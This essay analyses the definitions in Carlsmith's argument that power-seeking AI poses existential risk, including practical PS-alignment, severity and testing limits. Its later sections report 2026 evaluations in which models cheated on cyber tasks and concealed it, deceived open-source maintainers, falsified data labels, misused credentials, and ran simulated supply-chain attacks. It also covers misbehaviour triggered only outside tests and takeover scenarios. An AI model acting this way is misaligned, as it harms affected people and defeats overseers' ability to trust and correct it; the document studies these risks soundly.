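# Hidden assumptions in the definitions of practical alignment and AI power-seeking

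## The six-premise argument and the definitions it uses

The argument from AI power-seeking is one of the main reasons philosophers and AI researchers give for thinking artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to this argument, people will build AI systems that plan ahead in pursuit of goals. Some of these systems will have goals their designers did not intend, and because power helps with nearly any goal, they will try to gain it at human expense. The idea goes back at least to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) set it out as an explicit argument with six premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised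 it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The premises rely on a few technical terms, and much of the criticism concerns those terms more than the forecasts. Critics object that the definitions treat alignment as a yes-or-no matter, assume there is a way to judge how a system will behave on inputs nobody has seen, and attribute coherent goals to AI systems. Whether these objections succeed depends on exactly what the terms cover.

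### The premises

All six claims concern the period up to 2070, and each one after premise 1 is conditional on those before it. In plain words:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness ("APS systems").
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build APS systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
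4. Some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 is a claim about relative difficulty, so it allows for developers building safe APS systems, perhaps a great many of them. But if a system that would seek power is much easier to build than one that would not, and it looks good enough to deploy, somebody will probably deploy it. An openly hostile system would find few buyers, so the premise depends on dangerous systems whose faults developers miss, underrate or tolerate for profit.

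Premise 4 requires that developers deploy such systems, that the systems encounter inputs that trigger power-seeking, and that the harm be large. The trillion-dollar threshold applies to the total harm from all the systems involved, so a long series of moderate incidents at different companies could reach it, as could a single disaster. Reaching it would not by itself mean that humans had permanently lost control of anything, which is the further claim made in premise 5.

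In the report's abstract, Carlsmith shortens premise 3 to a contrast between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, although the premise's full wording does not use the word "aligned". The short form is much easier to remember but also easier to misread, because both words stand for definitions that he builds up in stages.

### What counts as an APS system

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He deliberately sets a low threshold, one that is roughly necessary but not sufficient for a system to be dangerous. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but it leaves more for the later premises to establish, because some APS systems might pose little threat even in large numbers.

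Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveler has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria. Carlsmith counts an AI system as an agentic planner if its behavior is close enough to this pattern that assuming the pattern yields good predictions, whatever algorithm the system runs and whether or not it stores an explicit list of goals. He stresses planning because people loosely say that a microwave is "trying" to warm food, but are less tempted to say that it is planning to.

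He does not require an agentic planner to maximize anything, plan in every situation, keep the same objectives across circumstances, or have long-term goals. It can consist of many parts, none of which plans. By this standard, the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero qualify, while thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. In 2021 he left open how to classify language models like OpenAI's GPT-3. A model that merely writes a business plan on request does not qualify, because it does not use the plan to choose its own outputs.

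Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the capability for agentic planning and planning-driven behavior as separate prerequisites of a takeover attempt. A language model may be able to plan without its answer in a given case resulting from a plan, and a prediction of power-seeking depends on both the ability and the behavior.

The remaining property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it uses represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

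### Misaligned behavior

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it happens because of a problem with the system's objectives. Suppose a system designed to make money on the stock market buys a share that then falls. The designer did not want the loss, but the behavior is not misaligned, because the system was trying to do the right thing and failed through lack of competence. Carlsmith compares two employees, one who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Misaligned behavior is like the theft, in which the employee competently does something the employer does not want.

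Carlsmith concedes that the definition is imprecise. He has no rigorous way to tell whether a behavior comes from a system's objectives or from its beliefs or skills. "Unintended" is also vague. He assumes that it generally covers lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting shutdown, but a designer might release a system despite thinking it quite likely to grab power. Carlsmith counts the power grab as unintended, though he admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled". Designers may also never have formed intentions about some situations, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. For these cases, he suggests asking whether the behavior would be unwanted.

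### Full and practical alignment

A system is fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any physically possible input. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for a language model. The range of physically possible inputs is enormous and includes Carlsmith's example of a bridge in Indiana that a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometer asteroid and a bolt of lightning all strike in the same millisecond. Rewriting the system's internals does not count as an input, just as, in Carlsmith's comparison, a soldier's loyalty need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery.

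Practical alignment is a much weaker condition, requiring only that a system show no misaligned behavior on any input it will in fact receive. Full alignment implies practical alignment, but not the reverse. Practical alignment also depends on circumstances, so the same program might be practically aligned in a sealed laboratory but not on the open internet. Designers can therefore shape the system's objectives so that it behaves well on some set of inputs X, and they can keep inputs outside X away from it. The larger X is, the less they depend on keeping inputs out.

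This definition differs slightly from premise 3. The definition refers to inputs that a system *will* receive, while the premise refers to inputs that it *would* receive if people deployed it. A system that nobody deploys might therefore satisfy the definition merely because it never had an occasion to misbehave. The argument needs the "would" reading, because premise 3 compares systems that developers might deploy.

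### Adding power-seeking

Most misaligned behavior has nothing to do with human extinction or disempowerment. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and may do serious harm, but the system is not seeking power in the sense of influence. It would be if it hacked into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when people tried to take control of the grid away from it.

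By power he means roughly whatever helps many different agents to pursue many different objectives in a given environment: money, computing resources, infrastructure, social influence. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort by a system to gain or keep such things in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. The two grades of alignment then carry over, with "PS" for power-seeking. A fully PS-aligned system shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and a practically PS-aligned system shows none on any input it will in fact receive. For a grid system that meets one of the bad storms, cuts off town B and does nothing else wrong, the four standards give these results:

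| Standard | Behavior it excludes | Inputs it covers | The grid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | All misaligned behavior | All physically possible ones | Fails |
| Practically aligned | All misaligned behavior | Those it will receive | Fails |
| Fully PS-aligned | Misaligned power-seeking | All physically possible ones | Depends on what it would do in other circumstances |
| Practically PS-aligned | Misaligned power-seeking | Those it will receive | Passes |

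Carlsmith connects ordinary misalignment to the dangerous kind with a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. The hypothesis is that if an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behavior comes from strategically aware planning toward problematic objectives, then by default we should expect it to be less than fully PS-aligned too. He presents this as an empirical generalization with possible exceptions. For example, a cleverer version of the grid system might plan strategically to favor town A without ever considering plans that involve gaining power. He doubts that such a system would be easy to produce, since it would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to notice.

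Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that a system is not *fully* PS-aligned, meaning that it would engage in misaligned power-seeking on some physically possible input. Premise 4 requires misaligned power-seeking on inputs that actually occur. Developers may be able to prevent this by restricting the system's abilities or circumstances, and Carlsmith treats their chances of success as a separate question.

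### Why he chose these terms

Earlier writing on AI risk often described advanced systems as maximizing a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on that model, so he used the loose, predictive test for agentic planning instead. People disagree about whether this test removes assumptions about goals from the argument.

The restriction to power-seeking has a different purpose, which is to set aside failures that humans have a fair chance of noticing and correcting before the harm becomes irreversible. A system that does not seek power can do damage only with the power it already has, and it will not resist people who try to stop it. The restriction does not exclude every minor case. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise keeps obeying human instructions. This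 is misaligned power-seeking, but on too small a scale to raise concern about the future of humanity.

Because the definition covers only inputs that actually occur, developers do not have to guarantee how a system would behave in every conceivable circumstance, which would be almost impossible. They also do not have to give it all of their own values. A house-cleaning robot, for example, does not need to know its owner's politics. Carlsmith considers it a warning sign if a system would seize power in some possible circumstance, but he holds that practical alignment is what people ultimately care about.

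These last two choices lower the standard of safety, which makes premise 3 harder to defend. The premise now has to show that it will be *much harder* to build a system that merely refrains from misaligned power-seeking in the situations it meets, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can build a flawless system.

### The 2025 restatement

Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced that he had cut the report to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press collection. That collection, *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), includes work by supporters and critics of the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

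The 2025 chapter, an abridgment of the 2021 version, appears to keep the definitions unchanged. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes his statement of the six premises directly from the chapter, apart from adding labels and dropping the conditional form, and it matches the 2021 abstract almost word for word. The definition of misaligned behavior that he quotes from the chapter is identical to the 2021 definition. These comparisons cover only the short premises and one definition, so they cannot rule out some trimming of the qualifications around practical PS-alignment. Still, an abridgment is unlikely to introduce new concepts, and objections to the 2021 terms very probably apply to the 2025 version.

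The short form is less precise, though. Its premise 3 contrasts "aligned" with "misaligned" systems without mentioning inputs, and its premise 4 has no trillion-dollar threshold. For simplicity, Thorstad discusses misalignment in terms of how desirable a system's goals are, whereas Carlsmith's definition concerns behavior. Thorstad expects much of his discussion to carry over, and he may well be right, but a reader has to check each point.

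### How a definition can carry a conclusion

Carlsmith writes that he would like many of his concepts to be more precise, and he urges readers to watch for ways the imprecision might mislead them. He considers muddiness about planning and objectives one of the most likely ways for arguments of this type to go wrong. A definition is a choice of words, so it cannot by itself be false, but it can introduce an assumption that needs evidence.

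A definition can make a premise true by stipulation. If someone defined an APS system as one that seeks power whenever power would help, the claim that APS systems seek power would need no evidence and would be uninformative. Carlsmith comes close to this at one point. His case relies on predicting that a system will seek power if it is planning toward problematic objectives, power would serve those objectives, and its models put it in a position to see this. He reports that he tried to build something like the validity of such predictions into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. This moves the burden of proof to premises 1 and 2, because one must then show that people will be able to build, and will want to build, systems that meet such a demanding definition.

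A word can also change its meaning between premises. On a loose reading of "agentic planning", any system that plans well enough to run a factory qualifies, and premise 2 is then quite plausible because businesses would pay for such systems. Premise 4 seems to need a stricter reading, on which the system plans so consistently that it will recognize and pursue opportunities for power even on inputs unlike those in its training. If premise 2 uses the loose reading and premise 4 the strict one, the argument is invalid, even if each premise sounds right on its own. Carlsmith warns against this shift from weaker to stronger concepts. Readers can check for it by replacing the word with its full definition wherever it occurs and asking whether the premises still look true together.

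Omissions are harder to spot, because the missing cases never come up for discussion. Misaligned power-seeking covers only what designers did not intend, so it excludes a system that follows its owner's instructions to help overthrow a government. Carlsmith also sets aside systems that value power for its own sake. An aligned system that builds a dangerous successor through an honest mistake still counts as aligned. These gaps make the conclusion narrower than the total risk from AI, and they can make a practically PS-aligned system sound safer than it is. A definition that leaves out intermediate cases can also make a system sound more dangerous than it is. If every system is classed as either PS-aligned or not, the police robot that pins down the wrong person once belongs in the same class as a system that would disempower everyone.

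## Degrees of misalignment under a yes-or-no label

The word "any" in the definition of practical PS-alignment makes it a condition on every input a system will receive, so a single failure violates it, however small the failure and however many inputs the system handles well. A police robot that briefly restrains a bystander therefore falls into the same class as a system that would disempower everyone.

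Carlsmith mentions another example of power-seeking that is not very worrying. A great hacker who writes poorly and tries to gain power through journalism is less of a threat than one who tries to gain it by hacking. But Carlsmith chooses not to narrow the definition further, so the argument has to account for severity somewhere else.

### One lapse in a billion inputs

If a deployed system receives N inputs and has an independent probability p of engaging in misaligned power-seeking on each, the probability that it never does so is (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pN), so the result depends on pN, the expected number of lapses.

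If p is one in a billion and N is one billion, the expected number of lapses is one, and the probability that the system is practically PS-aligned is about 37%. Even a system this reliable is more likely than not to fail the standard. If it fails, it will probably have only one or two lapses, since the probability of exactly one is also about 37% and the probability of three or more is only 8%. The table gives the probability of a perfect record for other values.

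| Probability of a lapse per input | 100 million inputs | 1 billion inputs | 10 billion inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 billion | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| One in 10 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One in 100 billion | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system can therefore become less likely to qualify as practically PS-aligned without any change in its objectives, simply because more people use it.

The calculation does not account for the kind of lapse. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include attempts to gain unauthorized sources of information and attempts to overpower humans. An assistant that once opens a file without permission, because the file would help it finish a task, could fail the standard just as a system that once attempts a coup would.

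This affects premise 3, which compares how hard it is to build systems with no such lapses with how hard it is to build attractive systems with at least one. For almost any complicated technology, a flawless version is much harder to build than a useful version with occasional faults. So premise 3 might be true even if every APS system were about as trustworthy as a conscientious employee. Carlsmith made the premise harder to defend by limiting it to inputs that systems would actually receive, but the word "any" makes it much easier to defend again for a heavily used system.

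The assumption of independence is probably false, because lapses tend to share causes. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 systems a developer might produce have no relevant flaw, and the other has a flaw that causes a lapse once in a million inputs. The average rate is still one in a billion, so the expected number of lapses over a billion inputs is the same as under independence. But the probability that a randomly chosen system has a perfect record over those inputs is 99.9% instead of 37%, and a flawed system will lapse about a thousand times. The probability of earning the label is therefore a poor guide to the expected harm.

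### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad uses the gap between slight and severe misalignment to object to what he calls the argument from misalignment, which he finds in Carlsmith and several other writers. The first premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. The conclusion is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to that degree.

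Thorstad's counterexample is a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. The system is misaligned because it has a goal that people would not want it to have, and developers might well deploy systems with flaws of this size. But there is no reason to expect such a system to disempower anyone. So if "misaligned" covers the green tea system, the claim about deployment is plausible but the claim about disempowerment is not. Restricting the word to systems that would accept human disempowerment makes the claim about deployment a bold forecast that needs its own evidence.

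He suggests two ways to strengthen the term. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent assigns significantly less disvalue to some types of human disempowerment than it should. Under *rapid swamping*, an agent values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

A toy model illustrates the difference. Let G be the value an agent places on what it could achieve by taking power, and let D be the disvalue it places on disempowering humans. The agent takes power only when G is greater than D. Suppose a decent agent would set D at one million. An agent with catastrophic underweighting might set D at 10 and take power for a gain of 50. An agent with rapid swamping might set D at one million but take power for a gain of two million. The green tea agent, with D at one million and G at 5, does not take power.

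The model also shows a weakness in the green tea example. "Slightly too much" describes how the agent compares ordinary outcomes, such as tea or coffee with breakfast. If the agent values every additional cup as much as the one before, and could convert a continent to tea plantations, G may grow past any fixed D. Whether the error stays slight depends on whether the value the agent places on more tea levels off, and on how much the agent can achieve.

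Aschenbrenner (2021), an outside reviewer of Carlsmith's 2021 report, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that if humans let an AI system take over, it would probably be only subtly misaligned, because people would fight hard against anything worse. He imagined a system that maximizes GDP, properly understood, and neglects opera as a result. Carlsmith replied that GDP would probably stop tracking human welfare if a system maximized it. He also expected that in most cases where humans lost power, they would have wanted to stop the process but been unable to.

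### Whether training failures produce severe misalignment

Thorstad considers two known kinds of training failure that might produce agents with catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. One, *reward mis-specification*, happens when designers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a far worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone alive tumors to run medical trials.

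*Goal misgeneralization* happens when a system learns a goal that works well during training but not in new situations. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then deforested environments where they were scarcer.

Thorstad accepts that these failures occur and that some will escape detection, but he doubts that they scale up. He argues that Russell's scenario depends on a system with such a primitive understanding of morality and instructions that its designers have to give it its goal as a bare formula. By contrast, he agrees with the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit a badly specified request. He also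 expects broader training to reduce the range of misgeneralizations, much as it does in humans, and notes that many of the standard examples come from very simple systems.

To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. It also answered clearly that collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

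### From moral understanding to behavior

This conversation is good evidence that a language model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about how a model would act during a long and difficult task. GPT-4o had nothing at stake and no means to carry out the plan, and Thorstad explicitly named the objectionable act in the question. One conversation is also unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-thousand failure.

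In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that every model it had tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The moral judgment GPT-4o expressed about an extreme hypothetical did not reliably carry over to these models' descriptions of their own minor misconduct.

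A more serious case followed within days. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' cyber misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

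These models learned from enormous amounts of text and could presumably have explained why it is wrong to deceive a volunteer programmer. A later test came closer to measuring the gap between understanding and behavior. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, in simulated cyber challenges and looked closely at a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead the model out of bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning considered the task's limits in all of these runs, but that the model often violated those limits anyway.

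None of this amounts to catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. The agents in the July incident were trying to solve a challenge that AISI had given them, and they placed too little weight on the interests of a few strangers. That is far less serious than accepting the disempowerment of humanity. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its scope to succeed, but in others agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed for a legitimate solution. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If an agent believed its targets were fictional, its beliefs may have been at fault rather than its objectives, in which case its behavior was not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense.

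Some of the newer evidence supports Thorstad. The testing organization Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. This explanation seems to have made a difference, as one would expect if the model's moral understanding guides its behavior. But Apollo cautioned that Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, which makes low rates of misbehavior weak evidence either way.

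Thorstad claims that no known failure is close to as severe as his opponents' argument requires, and this has held up so far. He expects it to remain true mainly because he thinks models understand morality well enough to avoid such failures. That reason looks weaker now than it did in his conversation with GPT-4o.

### The same weights in different deployments

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and a developer can copy them unchanged into many products. Practical alignment depends on the inputs a system receives, so if two customers run identical copies of a model, one copy can be practically PS-aligned while the other is not.

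Suppose the police robot's objectives give slightly too much weight to making arrests, so that when a suspect escapes into a crowd, it grabs a bystander. This is misaligned behavior, whereas pinning down the wrong person because it mistook one face for another would be a failure of competence. The robot is practically PS-aligned in a village with no crowds but not in a city. In either place, it would release a bystander as soon as an officer told it to, so the label differs even though the danger of a takeover is the same.

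AISI's tests of Astra show how much context can matter. When the description of the simulated challenge left open whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI edited the description to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra, with the same weights, took such actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). If these actions count as misaligned power-seeking, both deployments fail the standard of practical PS-alignment.

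Developers can use this sensitivity by restricting a system's inputs, but it also means that behavior in one deployment, whether good or bad, is limited evidence about behavior in the next. AISI stresses that the conditions of its July tests do not reflect ordinary use of these models, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### Misaligned agents that others keep in check

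Aschenbrenner's best-known objection in his review is a comparison with China, which he describes as a very misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power. He makes a similar point about Amazon, which has a great deal of power and goals that differ from society's. He thinks competition and correction are generally very good at keeping such agents in check, and he expects them to work on misaligned AI systems too.

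Neither China nor Amazon is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, which refers to the intentions of a system's designers. Aschenbrenner uses the word more loosely, for agents whose goals other people have reason to oppose. His comparison still shows that the label leaves out how strong everyone else is and how hard they resist, which also affect how much power a capable, power-seeking agent with objectionable goals will end up with.

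Carlsmith replies that competition among powerful agents may not help those too weak to compete. No single human has taken over the world, and human institutions restrain one another, but chimpanzees remain disempowered relative to humans as a whole. He imagines a world dominated by AI systems that each maximize clicks on a different website. The systems are matched evenly enough to keep each other in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. On this view, the comparison with China is reassuring only if humans, together with the AI tools they control, remain competitive. China has no advantage over the rest of humanity like the one humans have over chimpanzees, so its example provides little evidence about whether humans would remain competitive with AI systems.

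### What the later premises and shared flaws add

A defender of the six-premise argument can agree that the label is coarse but reply that premise 3 is not meant to establish severity. Premise 4 requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and premise 5 requires permanent disempowerment. The police robot may help make premise 3 true, but it is not enough to establish premise 4.

This is a fair account of the argument's structure, and it answers the charge that Carlsmith confuses trivial lapses with catastrophes. But it limits what premise 3 can contribute, because evidence that perfect behavior is hard to achieve supports premise 3 without giving much support to premise 4. A reader who accepts premise 3 because of the (1 − p)^N calculation should find premise 4 less probable than one who accepts premise 3 because they expect rapid swamping, and this affects their overall estimate when they combine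 the probabilities. The monetary threshold applies to total harm, so it can be reached without any single system attempting anything like a coup.

Another reply is that small flaws become more dangerous when many systems share them. If a developer runs a million copies of the same weights, a situation that causes one copy to lapse will probably cause others to lapse too. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different kinds of AI systems would fail in a highly correlated way. Carlsmith answered that such failures would have an obvious common cause if people had not worked out how to build PS-aligned APS systems at all. In that case, everyone who builds APS systems will build misaligned ones. The correlation would matter even if these systems did not coordinate their deceptions or collaborate.

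The incidents of July 2026 showed that failures can also spread between agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so even the 122 runs were not independent trials.

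When many AI systems share a flaw, the harm multiplies, but people do not necessarily lose control. If a million police robots all made arrests too readily, that would be a serious public problem, but people could still correct it as long as each robot obeyed an order to stop. A shared flaw is much more alarming when it affects how the systems respond to correction.

Some properties that come in degrees may also warrant a pass-or-fail standard. A vault with one hidden entrance is insecure, however small the entrance, because thieves will look for it. A strategically aware system might likewise look for the rare situations in which power-seeking would succeed, and their small share of its inputs would then be misleading. A permanent takeover would have to happen only once, so it makes sense to require that a system never engage in behavior that serious on any input.

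The difficulty is that the word "any" covers even trivial behavior. One remedy is to keep the word but add a severity level s, so that a system passes at s if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking more serious than s. The police robot would fail at the lowest levels and pass at the higher ones, while a system that would attempt a coup would fail at all but the very highest. Practical PS-alignment is the special case in which s is zero.

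### Measuring rates and severity

OpenAI already grades misaligned behavior by severity, from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking for approval. Severity 4 is behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Before releasing Astra, the company took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past use and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would continue them. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received any at severity 4.

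Both models fail a standard that allows no severe flags. If these rates held in ordinary use and the flags were independent, Astra would have about a 53% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a severe flag, compared with 26% for Sol. Over 10,000 tasks, Astra's chance would fall to 0.2% and Sol's to about one in 700,000. With enough use, a yes-or-no verdict would not show that Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol. The flags do not measure power-seeking specifically. OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to overeagerness and overly permissive readings of instructions. In one of its examples, however, Astra extracted a secret credential and used it without permission, which comes close to power-seeking on a small scale.

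Rates also depend on whether runs or actions are counted. In AISI's July incident, Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one of its 35 runs (about 3%), which leaves nine affected runs among the 43 that involved Mythos 5 (about 21%). Counting actions makes the difference look larger, but AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

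On September 28, 2026, AISI published results from a new evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which are attempts to compromise software that other people rely on. All of the attacks were simulated. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra without its cyber classifiers completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's and Apollo's tests.

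| Test | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with a flag at severity 3 or higher | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Coding tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 | OpenAI | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace tasks, with no policy on when to ask the user | OpenAI | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| The same tasks, with such a policy | OpenAI | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Attacks on a forbidden shortcut planted in very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
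| Falsified labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Simulated supply-chain attacks | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Which model is "more aligned" depends on the row of the table. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, notes that the gap between the models is enormous on the planted shortcut but only two- or threefold in realistic work. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular misbehaviors without fixing an underlying problem. That could explain the pattern, but tests of different difficulty would produce uneven gaps anyway, and the workplace gap is more than fivefold without a policy on when to ask the user. The post also says flags at severity 1 and 2 are almost equally common in the two models, but OpenAI's figures show about 30% fewer for Astra.

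*GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong post, objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from rates on mundane tasks. This is a good reason not to reduce the table to a single verdict, since a low rate of careless credential use is weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real opportunity to escape human control. OpenAI concedes a version of this point. Astra did not attempt the planted shortcut, but the company cautioned that this does not establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real-world settings.

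## Judging alignment on inputs nobody has seen

OpenAI's caution about Astra applies to tests in general. A test records what a system did on the inputs someone tried, but both full and practical PS-alignment also depend on how the system would behave on untried inputs.

Some of the missing evidence becomes available after a system is deployed, as its operators learn which inputs it actually receives. If they retire a grid controller after ten years, they can judge from its records whether it was practically PS-aligned, provided they would have noticed any misbehavior.

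Premise 3 also covers systems that never leave the laboratory and so never produce such a record, because it refers to the inputs that systems would encounter *if deployed*. Developers tend to hold back systems that test badly, so the history of deployed systems mostly covers those that tested well. The answer may also depend on which deployment one imagines, since a model would meet different inputs as a hospital assistant than as a stock trader. Finally, premise 3 compares how hard it is to build whole classes of systems, including designs nobody has attempted, and evidence about those designs has to come from systems that resemble them.

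For full PS-alignment, even a complete history would be too little, because nearly all physically possible inputs will never occur.

The difficulty of checking behavior on unseen inputs doesn't make Carlsmith's definitions defective, because they describe how a system behaves, whether or not anyone can check. Similarly, "This bridge will never collapse" is true or false even if no engineer can find out which. But a reader who assigns a probability to premise 3 needs some way to judge unseen behavior, and so does a developer deciding whether to deploy a system.

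### What clean tests support

If a system has a probability p of misaligned power-seeking on each input, its probability of passing n independent tests without a lapse is, as before, roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one lapse more than 95% of the time, so when a system passes all n tests, statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on its failure rate.

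With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A system that failed at that rate would lapse about 300,000 times in a billion inputs. To lower the bound to one expected lapse in a billion inputs, a developer needs 3 billion clean tests. Practical PS-alignment requires a perfect record, and for a system at the bound to have a 95% chance of one over a billion inputs, the developer would need about 58 billion clean tests.

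The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. How probable a flawless system is depends on what else might be true. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be flawless or to have one particular flaw. After 10,000 clean tests, her confidence depends heavily on which flaw she had in mind:

| The flaw she considered | Probability that the system is flawless, after the tests |
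|---|---|
| Lapses once in 1,000 inputs | 99.995% |
| Lapses once in 1 million inputs | 50.25% |
| Lapses only outside tests | 50% |

A flaw that causes one lapse in a million inputs would still produce about 1,000 lapses in a billion, and a clean test record barely lowers the probability that the system has such a flaw. It doesn't change the probability of a flaw that shows only outside tests, because a system with that flaw would do as well on the tests as a flawless one.

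### When deployment differs from testing

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what happens when they are not. It considers models that misbehave only on certain "trigger" inputs, which make up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of the inputs in deployment. A tester needs about 3/ε tests for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, which is the same bound rearranged. This number does not depend on δ, although δ determines how much harm the model will do.

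One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, owned by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose snow falls in one test drive in 100,000 and the car always fails in it. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 test drives will include no snow. If they include none and the car does nothing else wrong, the 3/n bound will put its failure rate below 0.03%, but the car will fail on nearly every trip the owner takes.

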